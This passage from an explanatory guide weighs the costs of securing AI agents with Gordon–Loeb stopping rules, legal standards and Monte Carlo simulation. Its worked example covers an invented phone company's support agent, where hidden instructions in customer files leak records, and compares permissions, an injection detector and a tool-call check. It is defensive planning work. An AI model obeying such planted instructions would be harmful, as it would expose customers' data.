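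In the same model, subsidizing the basic rating can leave companies stuck there, because the next star then offers less by comparison. Kanai and Matsuura call this the "checkbox compliance trap". This result comes from simulations, and the scheme is too new to show whether companies will behave this way.

### Attackers who respond to spending

The original Gordon–Loeb model assumes that spending doesn't change how often people attack. Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue (2008), in *Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment*, argue that standard investment analysis is incomplete because it ignores how hackers adjust to what a company does.

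Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, add an attacker who stops when further attempts no longer pay. Let s be the chance that one attempt succeeds, c the cost of an attempt and G the attacker's gain from a breach. The attacker doesn't try at all if:

s ≤ 1 − e^(−c/G)

When the gain is much larger than the cost, this is approximately c/G. Suppose the retailer's customer list is worth $50,000 to an attacker and each attempt costs $500. The attacker gives up when the success rate falls to about 1%. With a loss of $1.36 million per leak, Ebel and Mitra's formulas give:

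| Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Chance of a leak | Retailer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32 | 81% | $1,095,000 |
| 2% | 35 | 51% | $687,000 |
| 1.2% | 16 | 17% | $233,000 |
| 0.9% | 0 | 0% | $0 |

Cutting the success rate from 5% to 2% saves about $408,000. A slightly smaller percentage cut, from 2% to 0.9%, saves $687,000 because the attacker gives up. The retailer's best choice may be to spend nothing, a moderate amount, or enough to deter the attacker completely, depending on how much deterrence costs. Complete deterrence can justify spending far more than 37% of the expected loss.

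This kind of deterrence is fragile. If better tools cut the cost of an attempt from $500 to $50, the retailer would have to reduce the attacker's success rate to about 0.1% to deter the same attacker. The model also depends on attackers knowing their chances and caring only about money. An operator that relies on deterrence should therefore keep enough monitoring to notice when attacks resume.

### Deploying less instead of defending more

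An operator can also reduce losses by using the model for fewer tasks. Suppose the retailer's agent saves $50,000 a year in staff time by reading documents that customers attach, and those documents cause $200,000 of expected loss. A $30,000 filter would prevent 80% of this loss.

| Choice | Staff time saved | Filter | Remaining loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read documents without a filter | $50,000 | $0 | $200,000 | −$150,000 |
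| Read documents with the filter | $50,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | −$20,000 |
| Stop reading documents | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The filter easily passes the stopping rule, since it avoids $160,000 of loss for $30,000. But the retailer would do even better to turn the feature off. Before buying a defense for a particular use, an operator should check that the use is worth more than the cost of the defense plus the remaining loss.

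*The Security Cost of Intelligence*, by Sukwoong Choi, models both decisions together. A company chooses its level of deployment, a, and its spending on defense, d. The AI's capability is θ, the severity of losses is λ, and μ measures how ready the organization is to use AI. The company's profit is:

(θ + μ)a − a²/2 − (a / (a + d)) × λaθ − d

The first two terms are the benefit of deployment, which grows more slowly as the company deploys more widely. The third is the expected loss, and the fourth is spending on defense. For a given level of deployment, the best spending is:

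d* = a(√(λθ) − 1)

If λθ is 1 or less, the best spending is zero. If it is 4, the company spends one unit on defense for each unit of deployment, and if it is 9, it spends two. Substituting this rule back into the profit formula gives the best deployment when λθ is above 1:

a* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

A more capable AI raises both the benefit of each unit of deployment and the potential loss. When λ is above 1 and θ is below λ, the effect on loss is larger, so the company deploys less AI as it becomes more capable. The table shows Choi's results with μ set to 2.

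| Capability (θ) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment with low losses (λ = 0.71) | 2.15 | 2.29 | 2.62 | 3.08 | 4.23 |
| Deployment with high losses (λ = 2) | 1.50 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.68 |

A company may make more profit by keeping an older model. At λ = 1.25, replacing a model of capability 0.5 with one of capability 2 lowers the company's profit from 1.76 to 1.69, even though the newer model is better at the work.

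This result depends on companies giving more capable AI broader access and authority. If a company upgrades its model but keeps the same narrow permissions, capability doesn't increase the potential loss and the effect disappears. The formula also leaves out the possibility that more capable models resist attacks better, as some recent models do against prompt injection. That would weaken or reverse the effect.

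The numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Choi sets λ to 1 for the global average breach cost and scales industries from there, so a retailer's value of 0.71 doesn't show that real retailers are safe from the effect. Permission limits can still recover their cost both by reducing losses and by letting a company use AI for more tasks.

### Losses that fall on outsiders

The stopping rule has so far included only the operator's own losses. But when an agent leaks customers' records, the customers may lose money that the operator never repays. *Investing in Cybersecurity* summarizes an extension of the Gordon–Loeb model that adds outsiders' losses to L, so that the 37% ceiling applies to the combined expected loss.

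Suppose the company in the earlier example would lose $2 million in a breach and outsiders would lose another $3 million, on the same basis. The combined expected loss is 0.3 × $5 million = $1.5 million.

| | Best for the company | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | $145,000 | $287,000 |
| Company's remaining expected loss | $245,000 | $155,000 |
| Outsiders' remaining expected loss | $367,000 | $232,000 |
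| Total | $757,000 | $675,000 |

The higher spending costs the company about $52,000 a year more than its own best choice and saves outsiders $135,000. Few companies would choose the higher spending without a legal duty, a contract or concern for the people affected.

Liability can close part of the gap by making the company pay for outsiders' losses. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, examine legal cases to judge how much of these losses courts make the company pay. They also extend the model to attacks that a defense diverts to another target, which saves money for the company but not for the public.

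Choi's model suggests that regulators should be able to require better defenses as well as restrict deployment. If λ is 1.25, θ and μ are both 2, and outsiders lose as much as the company does, the company would choose a deployment of 1.84. A regulator that could set both deployment and defense would allow 0.53, while one that could only restrict deployment would allow 0.26, because the company would still spend too little on defense.

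### What the law counts as enough

Courts have long faced the question of how much safety is enough. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor, Judge Learned Hand proposed that an owner is negligent if:

B < P × L

Under the Hand formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. Applied to each additional precaution, the formula becomes a rule for when to stop spending that counts other people's losses as well as the defender's own. It is a way of reasoning about negligence, and courts usually don't have the figures to calculate it.

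British safety law can require employers to spend more than a reduction in risk is worth. They must reduce risks to health and safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The law sets no fixed ratio of cost to benefit, but Britain's Health and Safety Executive has cited ratios proposed at a nuclear power inquiry, which ranged from 2 for low risks to the public to 10 for high ones.

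These tests can give very different results in the retailer's harmful-advice scenario. The retailer expects to pay $30,000 a year for one claim. Suppose three other customers suffer equally serious injuries each year but never complain, so the total annual harm is $120,000. A check that prevents 90% of this harm would save the retailer $27,000 a year and reduce total harm by $108,000.

| Yearly cost of the check | Retailer's own stopping rule | Hand formula | Gross disproportion, with a factor of 2 |
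|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| $75,000 | Don't buy | Buy | Buy |
| $150,000 | Don't buy | Don't buy | Buy |
| $250,000 | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy |

The British test concerns health and safety, so it wouldn't apply to refund fraud or an ordinary data leak. It is uncertain how courts would apply it to a chatbot's advice.

Some EU duties apply no matter how small the operator's own losses are. The General Data Protection Regulation requires security appropriate to the risk. An organization may consider what a measure costs, but it must weigh that cost against the risk to the people whose data it holds. It must also report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours if feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

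The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties took effect in August 2025. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, include human oversight and resistance to attack. The EU has postponed those requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

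An operator should first find the cheapest set of defenses that meets its legal duties, then use the stopping rule to decide whether to add more. If it treated a legal duty as just another expected loss, the stopping rule would lead it to break the law when, for example, compliance costs $80,000 and the expected fine is $20,000.

### Hard limits on catastrophic misuse

Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their model because few people would accept a small chance of ruin, even if the expected loss is low. For misuse that could kill many people, a developer might instead set a hard limit on the yearly risk and spend whatever it takes to stay below it.

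One argument for a hard limit is that a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a model creates a one-in-10,000 chance each year of $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but a company worth $50 million would expect to lose at most $5,000 a year. If it counted only its own losses, it would reject a $100,000 defense that halved the risk, even though the defense would prevent $500,000 of expected harm. Unlimited liability wouldn't solve this, because the company couldn't pay for the full harm.

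Hard limits also protect against mistaken or self-serving estimates. Nobody has a long record of such catastrophes, so an honest estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. A developer under pressure to release a model could easily choose figures that make an expensive safeguard look unnecessary, but a limit set in advance is harder to argue away. Another reason for a hard limit is that victims of a catastrophe can't be compensated afterward the way a retailer can refund a customer.

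The main objection is that a risk limit set without regard to cost can require enormous spending for a tiny reduction in risk. The same money might save more lives elsewhere. Strict filters also block legitimate work, including research on vaccines and treatments, and the people who lose out may be hard to identify. If an equally capable model is available without safeguards, one developer's limit may prevent very little harm.

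A hard limit on risk still requires the developer to estimate its risk and show that it is below the limit. Even thousands of failed test attacks may not prove this. A developer could meet a limit of zero risk only by withdrawing the model or the capability.

A developer can make these disagreements easier to settle by calculating the price that a limit implies. Suppose it has three sets of safeguards to choose from:

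| Safeguards | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Extra cost per catastrophe avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $200,000 | 5 in 100,000 | – |
| Strong | $500,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $7.5 billion |
| Strongest | $2,000,000 | 0.5 in 100,000 | $300 billion |

A limit of one in 100,000 requires the strong set. Moving up from the basic set costs $300,000 and lowers the risk by four in 100,000, or $7.5 billion per catastrophe avoided. If the catastrophe would plausibly cause more harm than that, ordinary cost-benefit analysis also supports the limit. A limit of 0.5 in 100,000 would need a much stronger justification, because the last step costs $300 billion per catastrophe avoided.

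The case for a hard limit is strongest when most of the harm would fall on outsiders, the developer couldn't pay for that harm, and the developer's safeguards would block help that people couldn't easily get elsewhere. Refund fraud meets none of these conditions, so the retailer can rely on the stopping rule there.

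## A full calculation with uncertain inputs

An invented phone company runs a support agent that handles 12 million conversations a year. The agent can look up accounts, issue refunds and read files that customers attach. The company expects to lose $30,000 a year to refund fraud and $150,000 a year to data leaks caused by hidden instructions. It is considering three defenses:

| Defense | Yearly cost | Cut in fraud loss | Cut in leak loss |
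|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter permissions, which limit refunds and the records the agent can open | $25,000 | 60% | 70% |
| Injection detector, which flags text that contains hidden instructions | $28,228 | 20% | 80% |
| Tool-call check, a second model that reviews each action before it runs | $30,000 | 50% | 50% |

All of these figures are assumptions except two parts of the detector's cost, which come from Waibl and colleagues' test of PIGuard.

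| Part of the detector's cost | Calculation | Basis | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 12 million checks at $0.019 per 1,000 | Measured price | $228 |
| Labor | Upkeep, testing and reviewing flags | Assumed | $10,000 |
| False refusals | 0.3% of 12 million, or 36,000, at $0.50 each | Measured rate, assumed cost | $18,000 |

PIGuard detected 92.1% of the injections in that test. The company assumes the detector would prevent only 80% of leak losses, because the test was a single run and didn't include agents or real traffic.

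### The answer with single figures

Three defenses have eight possible combinations, few enough to calculate them all. The table assumes that each defense removes a fixed percentage of whatever loss the others leave.

| Defenses | Yearly cost | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| Permissions | $25,000 | $57,000 | $82,000 |
| Detector | $28,228 | $54,000 | $82,228 |
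| Tool-call check | $30,000 | $90,000 | $120,000 |
| Permissions and detector | $53,228 | $18,600 | $71,828 |
| Permissions and tool-call check | $55,000 | $28,500 | $83,500 |
| Detector and tool-call check | $58,228 | $27,000 | $85,228 |
| All three | $83,228 | $9,300 | $92,528 |

Permissions are the best first purchase by a very small margin. They cost $25,000 and save $123,000, a net gain of $98,000, compared with $97,772 for the detector.

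The detector would save $126,000 on its own but only $38,400 after permissions, because permissions have already removed most of the loss. That is still $10,172 more than it costs, so the company should add it. The tool-call check would save $90,000 on its own but only $9,300 as the third defense. It costs $30,000 a year, so under the stopping rule the company should not add it.

If the company had judged each defense separately, it would have bought all three and paid $20,700 a year too much. The three separate savings add up to $339,000, almost twice the loss the company started with.

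### Break-even points

Before it does anything more elaborate, the company can calculate a break-even point for each doubtful input.

With permissions in place, $12,000 of fraud loss and $45,000 of leak loss remain. The detector prevents $2,400 of the fraud loss, so to cover its cost it must also prevent $25,828 of the leak loss, or 57%. The assumed 80% is well above this, but the detector could prevent less than 57% if the leaks that get past the permissions are also the hardest to detect.

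The break-even cost of a false refusal is:

($38,400 − $228 − $10,000) / 36,000 ≈ $0.78

The assumed $0.50 per false refusal is close to this limit. It would be reasonable if most customers reworded a blocked message. At the online retailer's $4, the detector would cost about $154,000 a year, which is more than it saves even when it is the only defense, and permissions alone would be the best choice.

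If each refusal costs $0.50, the detector also costs more than it saves when it flags more than about 0.47% of harmless conversations. It flagged at least 8.6% of clean contracts in the tests by Heimann and colleagues, so the company should measure the false-positive rate on its own customers' messages and files.

### Replacing single figures with ranges

Break-even points show how wrong an estimate can be before the decision changes, but not how likely such an error is. To estimate that likelihood, the company needs a range for each uncertain input.

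| Input | Single figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Expected leak loss with no defenses | $150,000 | 90% chance of $30,000 to $400,000 |
| Share of leak loss that permissions prevent | 70% | 50%, 70% or 90%, equally likely |
| Share of the remaining leak loss that the detector prevents | 80% | 75% chance of 90%, 25% chance of 50% |
| Yearly cost of false refusals | $18,000 | 90% chance of $5,000 to $42,000 |

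The two dollar ranges follow lognormal distributions. The detector's range has only two values because the main uncertainty is whether attackers will find a way around it. The average of each range equals its single-figure estimate. The company's other inputs are fixed to keep the example simple.

These ranges rest heavily on judgment. In *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (2016), Douglas Hubbard and Richard Seiersen recommend training experts to give realistic ranges, then using those ranges in a simulation. Hubbard's consulting firm has trained more than 900 people, according to *Explaining ‘How to Measure Anything’* (2014), an article he co-wrote for Analytics. Before training, people who said they were 90% certain were often right less than 60% of the time. After about half a day of training, roughly 80% of people were right about as often as they expected to be.

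The firm sells this training, so independent results would be more convincing. Estimates of common events are also easier to check than estimates of rare ones. *Reducing cybersecurity risk* (Analytics, 2016), a favorable review of the book, acknowledges that confirmed insider attacks are rare and take a long time to investigate, which makes forecasts of them hard to assess. The reviewer, Doug Samuelson, has written with Hubbard.

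Austin (2016), in *Cipher Book Review, Issue E134*, also recommends the book and praises it for explaining how its spreadsheets work. But Austin finds some of it polemical because it implies that people who disagree don't understand statistics. Austin also objects to the name "Monte Carlo", which a former professor reserved for a way of integrating difficult functions, though most security analysts now use it for any simulation with random inputs.

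### Monte Carlo simulation step by step

Monte Carlo simulation repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. For the phone company, the steps are:

1. Draw a random value for each of the four uncertain inputs. Values that the company considers more likely come up more often.
2. Use those values to calculate the total of cost and remaining loss for all eight combinations.
3. Record which combination has the lowest total.
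4. Repeat the first three steps 10,000 times.
5. Count how often each combination won, and average its totals.

A spreadsheet can do this. Three possible draws show how the winner changes:

| | Draw A | Draw B | Draw C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected leak loss | $60,000 | $300,000 | $110,000 |
| Permissions prevent | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| Detector prevents | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Cost of false refusals | $12,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
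| Total with permissions alone | $55,000 | $187,000 | $48,000 |
| Total with the detector alone | $52,228 | $84,228 | $104,228 |
| Total with both | $58,628 | $79,828 | $65,328 |
| Winner | Detector | Both | Permissions |

With enough draws, the results settle at about these values:

| Choice | Share of draws won | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions alone | 46% | $82,000 |
| Detector alone | 27% | $82,228 |
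| Permissions and detector | 22% | $71,828 |
| Any combination with the tool-call check | 6% | $83,500 or more |
| No defense | Under 1% | $180,000 |

The combination with the lowest average total has the lowest total in only 22% of the draws. Even compared with permissions alone, adding the detector saves money in just 47% of draws. It still lowers the average total because it saves much more in those draws than it loses in the others. With the other inputs at their averages, adding the detector loses about $18,600 if the expected leak loss is $30,000, but saves about $70,200 if it is $400,000. A company that wants the lowest expected cost should therefore compare average totals, not how often each combination has the lowest total.

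The average totals match the earlier table exactly because the calculation only adds and multiplies inputs, and the average of a product of independent inputs is the product of their averages. The simulated averages would differ from the table if the inputs depended on each other, or if the formula included a limit, such as an insurance deductible.

Inputs often depend on each other. Suppose a new kind of attack raises the leak loss and gets past the detector, so the expected leak loss is $240,000 when the detector is weak and $120,000 when it is strong. The average leak loss is still $150,000, and the detector still prevents 80% on average. But the detector's average net saving after permissions falls from $10,172 to $7,472, because the detector is weakest when the expected leak loss is highest. The simulation should draw dependent inputs jointly.

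Running 10,000 draws keeps the random error in each share to about one percentage point. More draws would reduce that error but would not correct a badly chosen range. An analyst can repeat the simulation with wider and narrower ranges to see how much they affect the results.

Casoria and colleagues simulated whether language models would pay for themselves in security operations centers, the teams that investigate alerts. They gave every uncertain input the same relative spread, because they had no evidence that some were more uncertain than others, and tested spreads from 5% to 35% of the average. In their most cautious scenario, some accurate models had at least an 80% chance of making a profit when the spread was 5% and setup costs were low, but none did when the spread was 25% or more. An operator that enters narrow ranges to make its estimate look precise can therefore make a doubtful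 purchase look safe.

### Which inputs matter most

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the result changes when an input changes. The simplest version moves one input at a time from the low end to the high end of its range while keeping the others at their averages. The table shows the detector's yearly net saving once permissions are in place. It also includes labor and the compute price, which the simulation kept fixed.

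| Input | Low and high values | Net saving at the low value | Net saving at the high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected leak loss | $30,000 and $400,000 | −$18,600 | $70,200 |
| Share that permissions prevent | 50% and 90% | $34,200 | −$13,800 |
| Cost of false refusals | $5,000 and $42,000 | $23,200 | −$13,800 |
| Share that the detector prevents | 50% and 90% | −$3,300 | $14,700 |
| Labor | $5,000 and $20,000 | $15,200 | $200 |
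| Compute price | A tenth and ten times the estimate | $10,400 | $8,100 |

The leak loss matters most by far. The compute price hardly matters, so a company would gain little from spending a week negotiating it. Casoria and colleagues likewise found that profit depended heavily on accuracy and the amount of work left for people, but little on the price of the model.

Changing one input at a time can miss combinations that turn a net saving into a loss. If false refusals cost $25,000 instead of $18,000, the detector still saves about $3,200 a year on net. If the leak loss is $120,000 instead of $150,000, it saves about $3,000. But if both happen, it loses about $4,000.

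*Measuring Return on Risk Reduction* (Stogner and Voicu, 2026) therefore also recommends stress tests, such as doubling the frequency of attacks or assuming that several defenses fail together. If leaks were twice as frequent, the detector's net saving would rise to about $46,200. The tool-call check would save only $13,800 as a third defense, so the company would still reject it.

If one software error disabled both the permission limits and the detector, the company would face the full expected loss of $180,000 while still paying for both. The tool-call check would then save $90,000 a year, unless the error disabled it too. For the check to be worth $30,000, the company would have to expect both other defenses to be disabled for about a quarter of the year. Testing that the defenses are switched on would cost much less than the check.

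### What a test is worth

Better information has a dollar value only if it could change a decision. The phone company plans to add the detector after tightening permissions, so a test is useful if it could show that the detector isn't worth buying. The value of perfect information about an input is:

average net saving when the company decides after learning the input − average net saving when it decides now

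Suppose a red-team test could show for certain whether attackers can get around the detector. There is a 75% chance that the detector prevents 90% of the remaining leak loss, in which case it has a net saving of $14,672 and the company buys it as planned. There is a 25% chance that it prevents only 50%, in which case it would lose $3,328 a year and the company can avoid buying it. The test is therefore worth:

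0.25 × $3,328 = $832 a year

If the result stayed valid for three years, the test would be worth about $2,500. Sixty hours of an analyst's time at $89 an hour would cost $5,340, so the company should not pay for that test to make this decision.

The same calculation for the other inputs gives:

| What the company could learn exactly | Value per year |
|---|---|
| Expected leak loss | $5,200 |
| Share of leak loss that permissions prevent | $4,600 |
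| Cost of false refusals | $2,000 |
| Share of the remaining loss that the detector prevents | $830 |
| Compute price, within the range tested | $0 |

A red-team test of the permissions is worth more than five times as much as a test of the detector. If the permissions prevent 90% of the leak loss, so little loss remains that the detector would cost $13,828 a year more than it saves. The company thinks there is a one-in-three chance of this, so knowing for certain whether to skip the detector is worth about $4,600.

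Real tests make mistakes, which lowers their value. Suppose testers attack the agent after the company tightens its permissions, and report whether the limits are strong enough to make the detector unnecessary. They correctly report strong limits in 80% of cases where permissions prevent 90% of the loss, and wrongly do so in 10% of the other cases. They then report strong limits a third of the time, and 80% of those reports are correct. After such a report, the detector's expected net saving is:

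0.8 × (−$13,828) + 0.1 × $10,172 + 0.1 × $34,172 ≈ −$6,600

The company would skip the detector and avoid an expected loss of $6,600. Since this happens a third of the time, the test is worth about $2,200 a year, less than half the value of a perfect one. That would pay for about 25 hours of testing if the result stayed valid for one year, or about 74 hours if it stayed valid for three.

These values cover only the decision about the detector. A test that finds a flaw in the permissions may be worth much more because staff can then fix the flaw. Samuelson also argues that the most important fact about a surveillance system is what it can't detect, and that one can estimate this only by running controlled attacks.

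It may still be best to start with the cheapest test, which is to run the detector for a month without letting it block anything and count how many harmless conversations it flags. Checking a million conversations would cost $19 in compute, and the company would also need time to connect the detector and review a sample of flags. This test would measure the false-positive rate but not the cost of each refusal, so it would provide only part of the $2,000 value.

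In more than 80 major decisions, Hubbard's firm compared the value of information about each input with what clients usually measured. It found that managers almost always measured the wrong things and neglected the inputs they knew least about, a pattern Hubbard calls the "measurement inversion". An operator choosing guardrails could easily make this mistake by comparing prices and benchmark scores in detail while guessing how much a leak would cost.

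### When rare losses dominate the average

The expected leak loss is the most valuable input to learn about, but it may also be the hardest. Suppose the company reached its $150,000 estimate by adding two kinds of leak:

- a 10% chance each year of an ordinary leak that costs $500,000, for an expected loss of $50,000;
- a 1-in-500 chance each year of an extreme leak that costs $50 million, for an expected loss of $100,000.

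Two-thirds of the estimate comes from an event that the company has never seen. If the chance of an extreme leak were 1 in 2,000, the expected leak loss would be only $75,000, and the detector would not be worth adding to permissions. It is worth adding only if the chance is at least about 1 in 870. The company can't tell from its own records whether the chance is that high, because ten years without an extreme leak would have a 98% probability if the chance were 1 in 500 and a 99.5% probability if it were 1 in 2,000.

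Data from other organizations may help, but the result depends on how analysts use it. Estimates of future cyber losses at financial firms varied widely with the statistical method, according to the trade article *Cyber modelling masks scale of potential losses, study finds*. Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK: Quantifying cyber risk*, reviewed studies of cyber harm and concluded that neither typical nor extreme losses are exceptional. That conclusion is a reason to doubt the most alarming estimates, but it doesn't give the chance of a $50 million leak at a particular company.

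An operator that can't estimate the average loss reliably may prefer to limit its worst loss. A common measure is value at risk, the amount that a year's losses have only a small chance, such as 5%, of exceeding. Carfora and Orlando (2024), in *Application of the Gordon Loeb model to security investment metrics*, estimated it for a generic US business by simulating millions of years. For each year, they drew the number of breaches, whether each was malicious or negligent, and how many records it exposed, then converted records to dollars. The average yearly loss was $23,647, but losses exceeded $135,382 in 5% of years.

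The two measures led to different budgets. Spending $5,103 a year on security gave the largest expected net benefit, $11,815. Spending $11,824 lowered the net benefit to $8,534 but cut the 5% worst-case loss from about $38,500 to $18,800. A business worried about a bad year might reasonably choose the larger budget.

However, the worst-case figures depend on Carfora and Orlando's doubtful assumption that spending reduces the worst-case loss by the same percentage as the average loss. This is reasonable for a defense that makes every breach cheaper, but not for one that makes breaches rarer. In their simulation, about 9% of years have a breach. If spending prevented 71% of breaches, only about 2.6% of years would have one, so the 5% worst-case loss would be zero, even though any breach that still happened would cost as much as before.

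The phone company has the same problem when it chooses between permissions and the detector. Suppose the detector prevents 80% of both kinds of leak. The permissions limit how many records a leak can expose, so an extreme leak costs $5 million instead of $50 million, and an ordinary one costs $350,000 instead of $500,000. The detector therefore cuts expected leak loss by 80% and the permissions cut it by 70%, as assumed throughout the example.

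| | Detector alone | Permissions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average total of cost and loss | $82,228 | $82,000 |
| Leak loss exceeded in only 5% of years | $0 | $350,000 |
| Average leak loss in the worst 5% of years | $600,000 | $536,000 |
| Largest possible leak loss | $50 million | $5 million |
| Yearly chance of that loss | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 500 |

The two choices are nearly equal in expected value. The detector looks better on 5% value at risk, because that measure excludes anything that happens less often than one year in 20. But if the company could not survive a loss above $10 million, it should clearly choose permissions first.

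Hubbard and Seiersen draw a loss exceedance curve, which plots the chance of losing more than each possible amount, so that they don't have to rely on a single percentile. Mullins's *Inherent and Residual Risk Simulation* describes a version of their model that compares the curves with and without defenses to a third curve showing the most risk the organization will tolerate. Suppose the phone company will accept no more than a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of losing over $10 million. The chance is 1 in 500 without defenses and 1 in 2,500 with the detector, so both exceed the limit. With permissions, the chance is zero as long as the record limit works.

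If permissions cost $60,000 a year instead of $25,000, the detector alone would be cheaper by about $34,800 a year on average. If the company still chose permissions to cap its worst loss, it would be paying that difference to avoid the 1-in-2,500 chance of ruin, or about $87 million for each ruinous leak avoided. The averages already include the $50 million cost of such a leak, so the cap would be worth it only if bankruptcy would cause at least another $87 million of harm, for example to staff, customers and shareholders. The company should first find out whether insurance or deleting old records could protect it for less.

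The cap is also only as reliable as the list of scenarios behind it. If staff forgot that the agent can reach a backup database, the true maximum could still be $50 million. The company should have someone try to exceed the record limit, and should recalculate its worst case if they succeed.

### When to calculate again

Stogner and Voicu warn that defenses can lose effectiveness over time, and recommend choosing in advance what to monitor after installation. The break-even points provide the warning levels. The phone company should repeat its calculation at least once a year, and sooner if any of these things happens:

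- The agent gets a new tool, a new data source or broader permissions. Any of these can raise the leak loss or weaken the record limit.
- The company replaces the model behind the agent, or the detector's developer releases an update. Both can change how many attacks succeed, and an update can also change the false-positive rate.
- An adaptive test shows that the detector prevents less than 57% of the leak loss that permissions leave.
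- The detector flags more than 0.47% of harmless conversations, or a false refusal turns out to cost more than $0.78.
- Traffic exceeds about 18.7 million conversations a year while losses stay the same. The extra false refusals would then cost more than the detector saves.
- The expected leak loss without defenses falls below about $108,000, for example because the company deletes old customer records.
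- A leak or near miss occurs, or someone publishes a new attack that works on the agent.
- The full cost of the tool-call check falls below $9,300 a year, which would make it worth buying as a third defense.
- A new law, contract or insurance policy changes what the company must do or how much of a loss it would bear.
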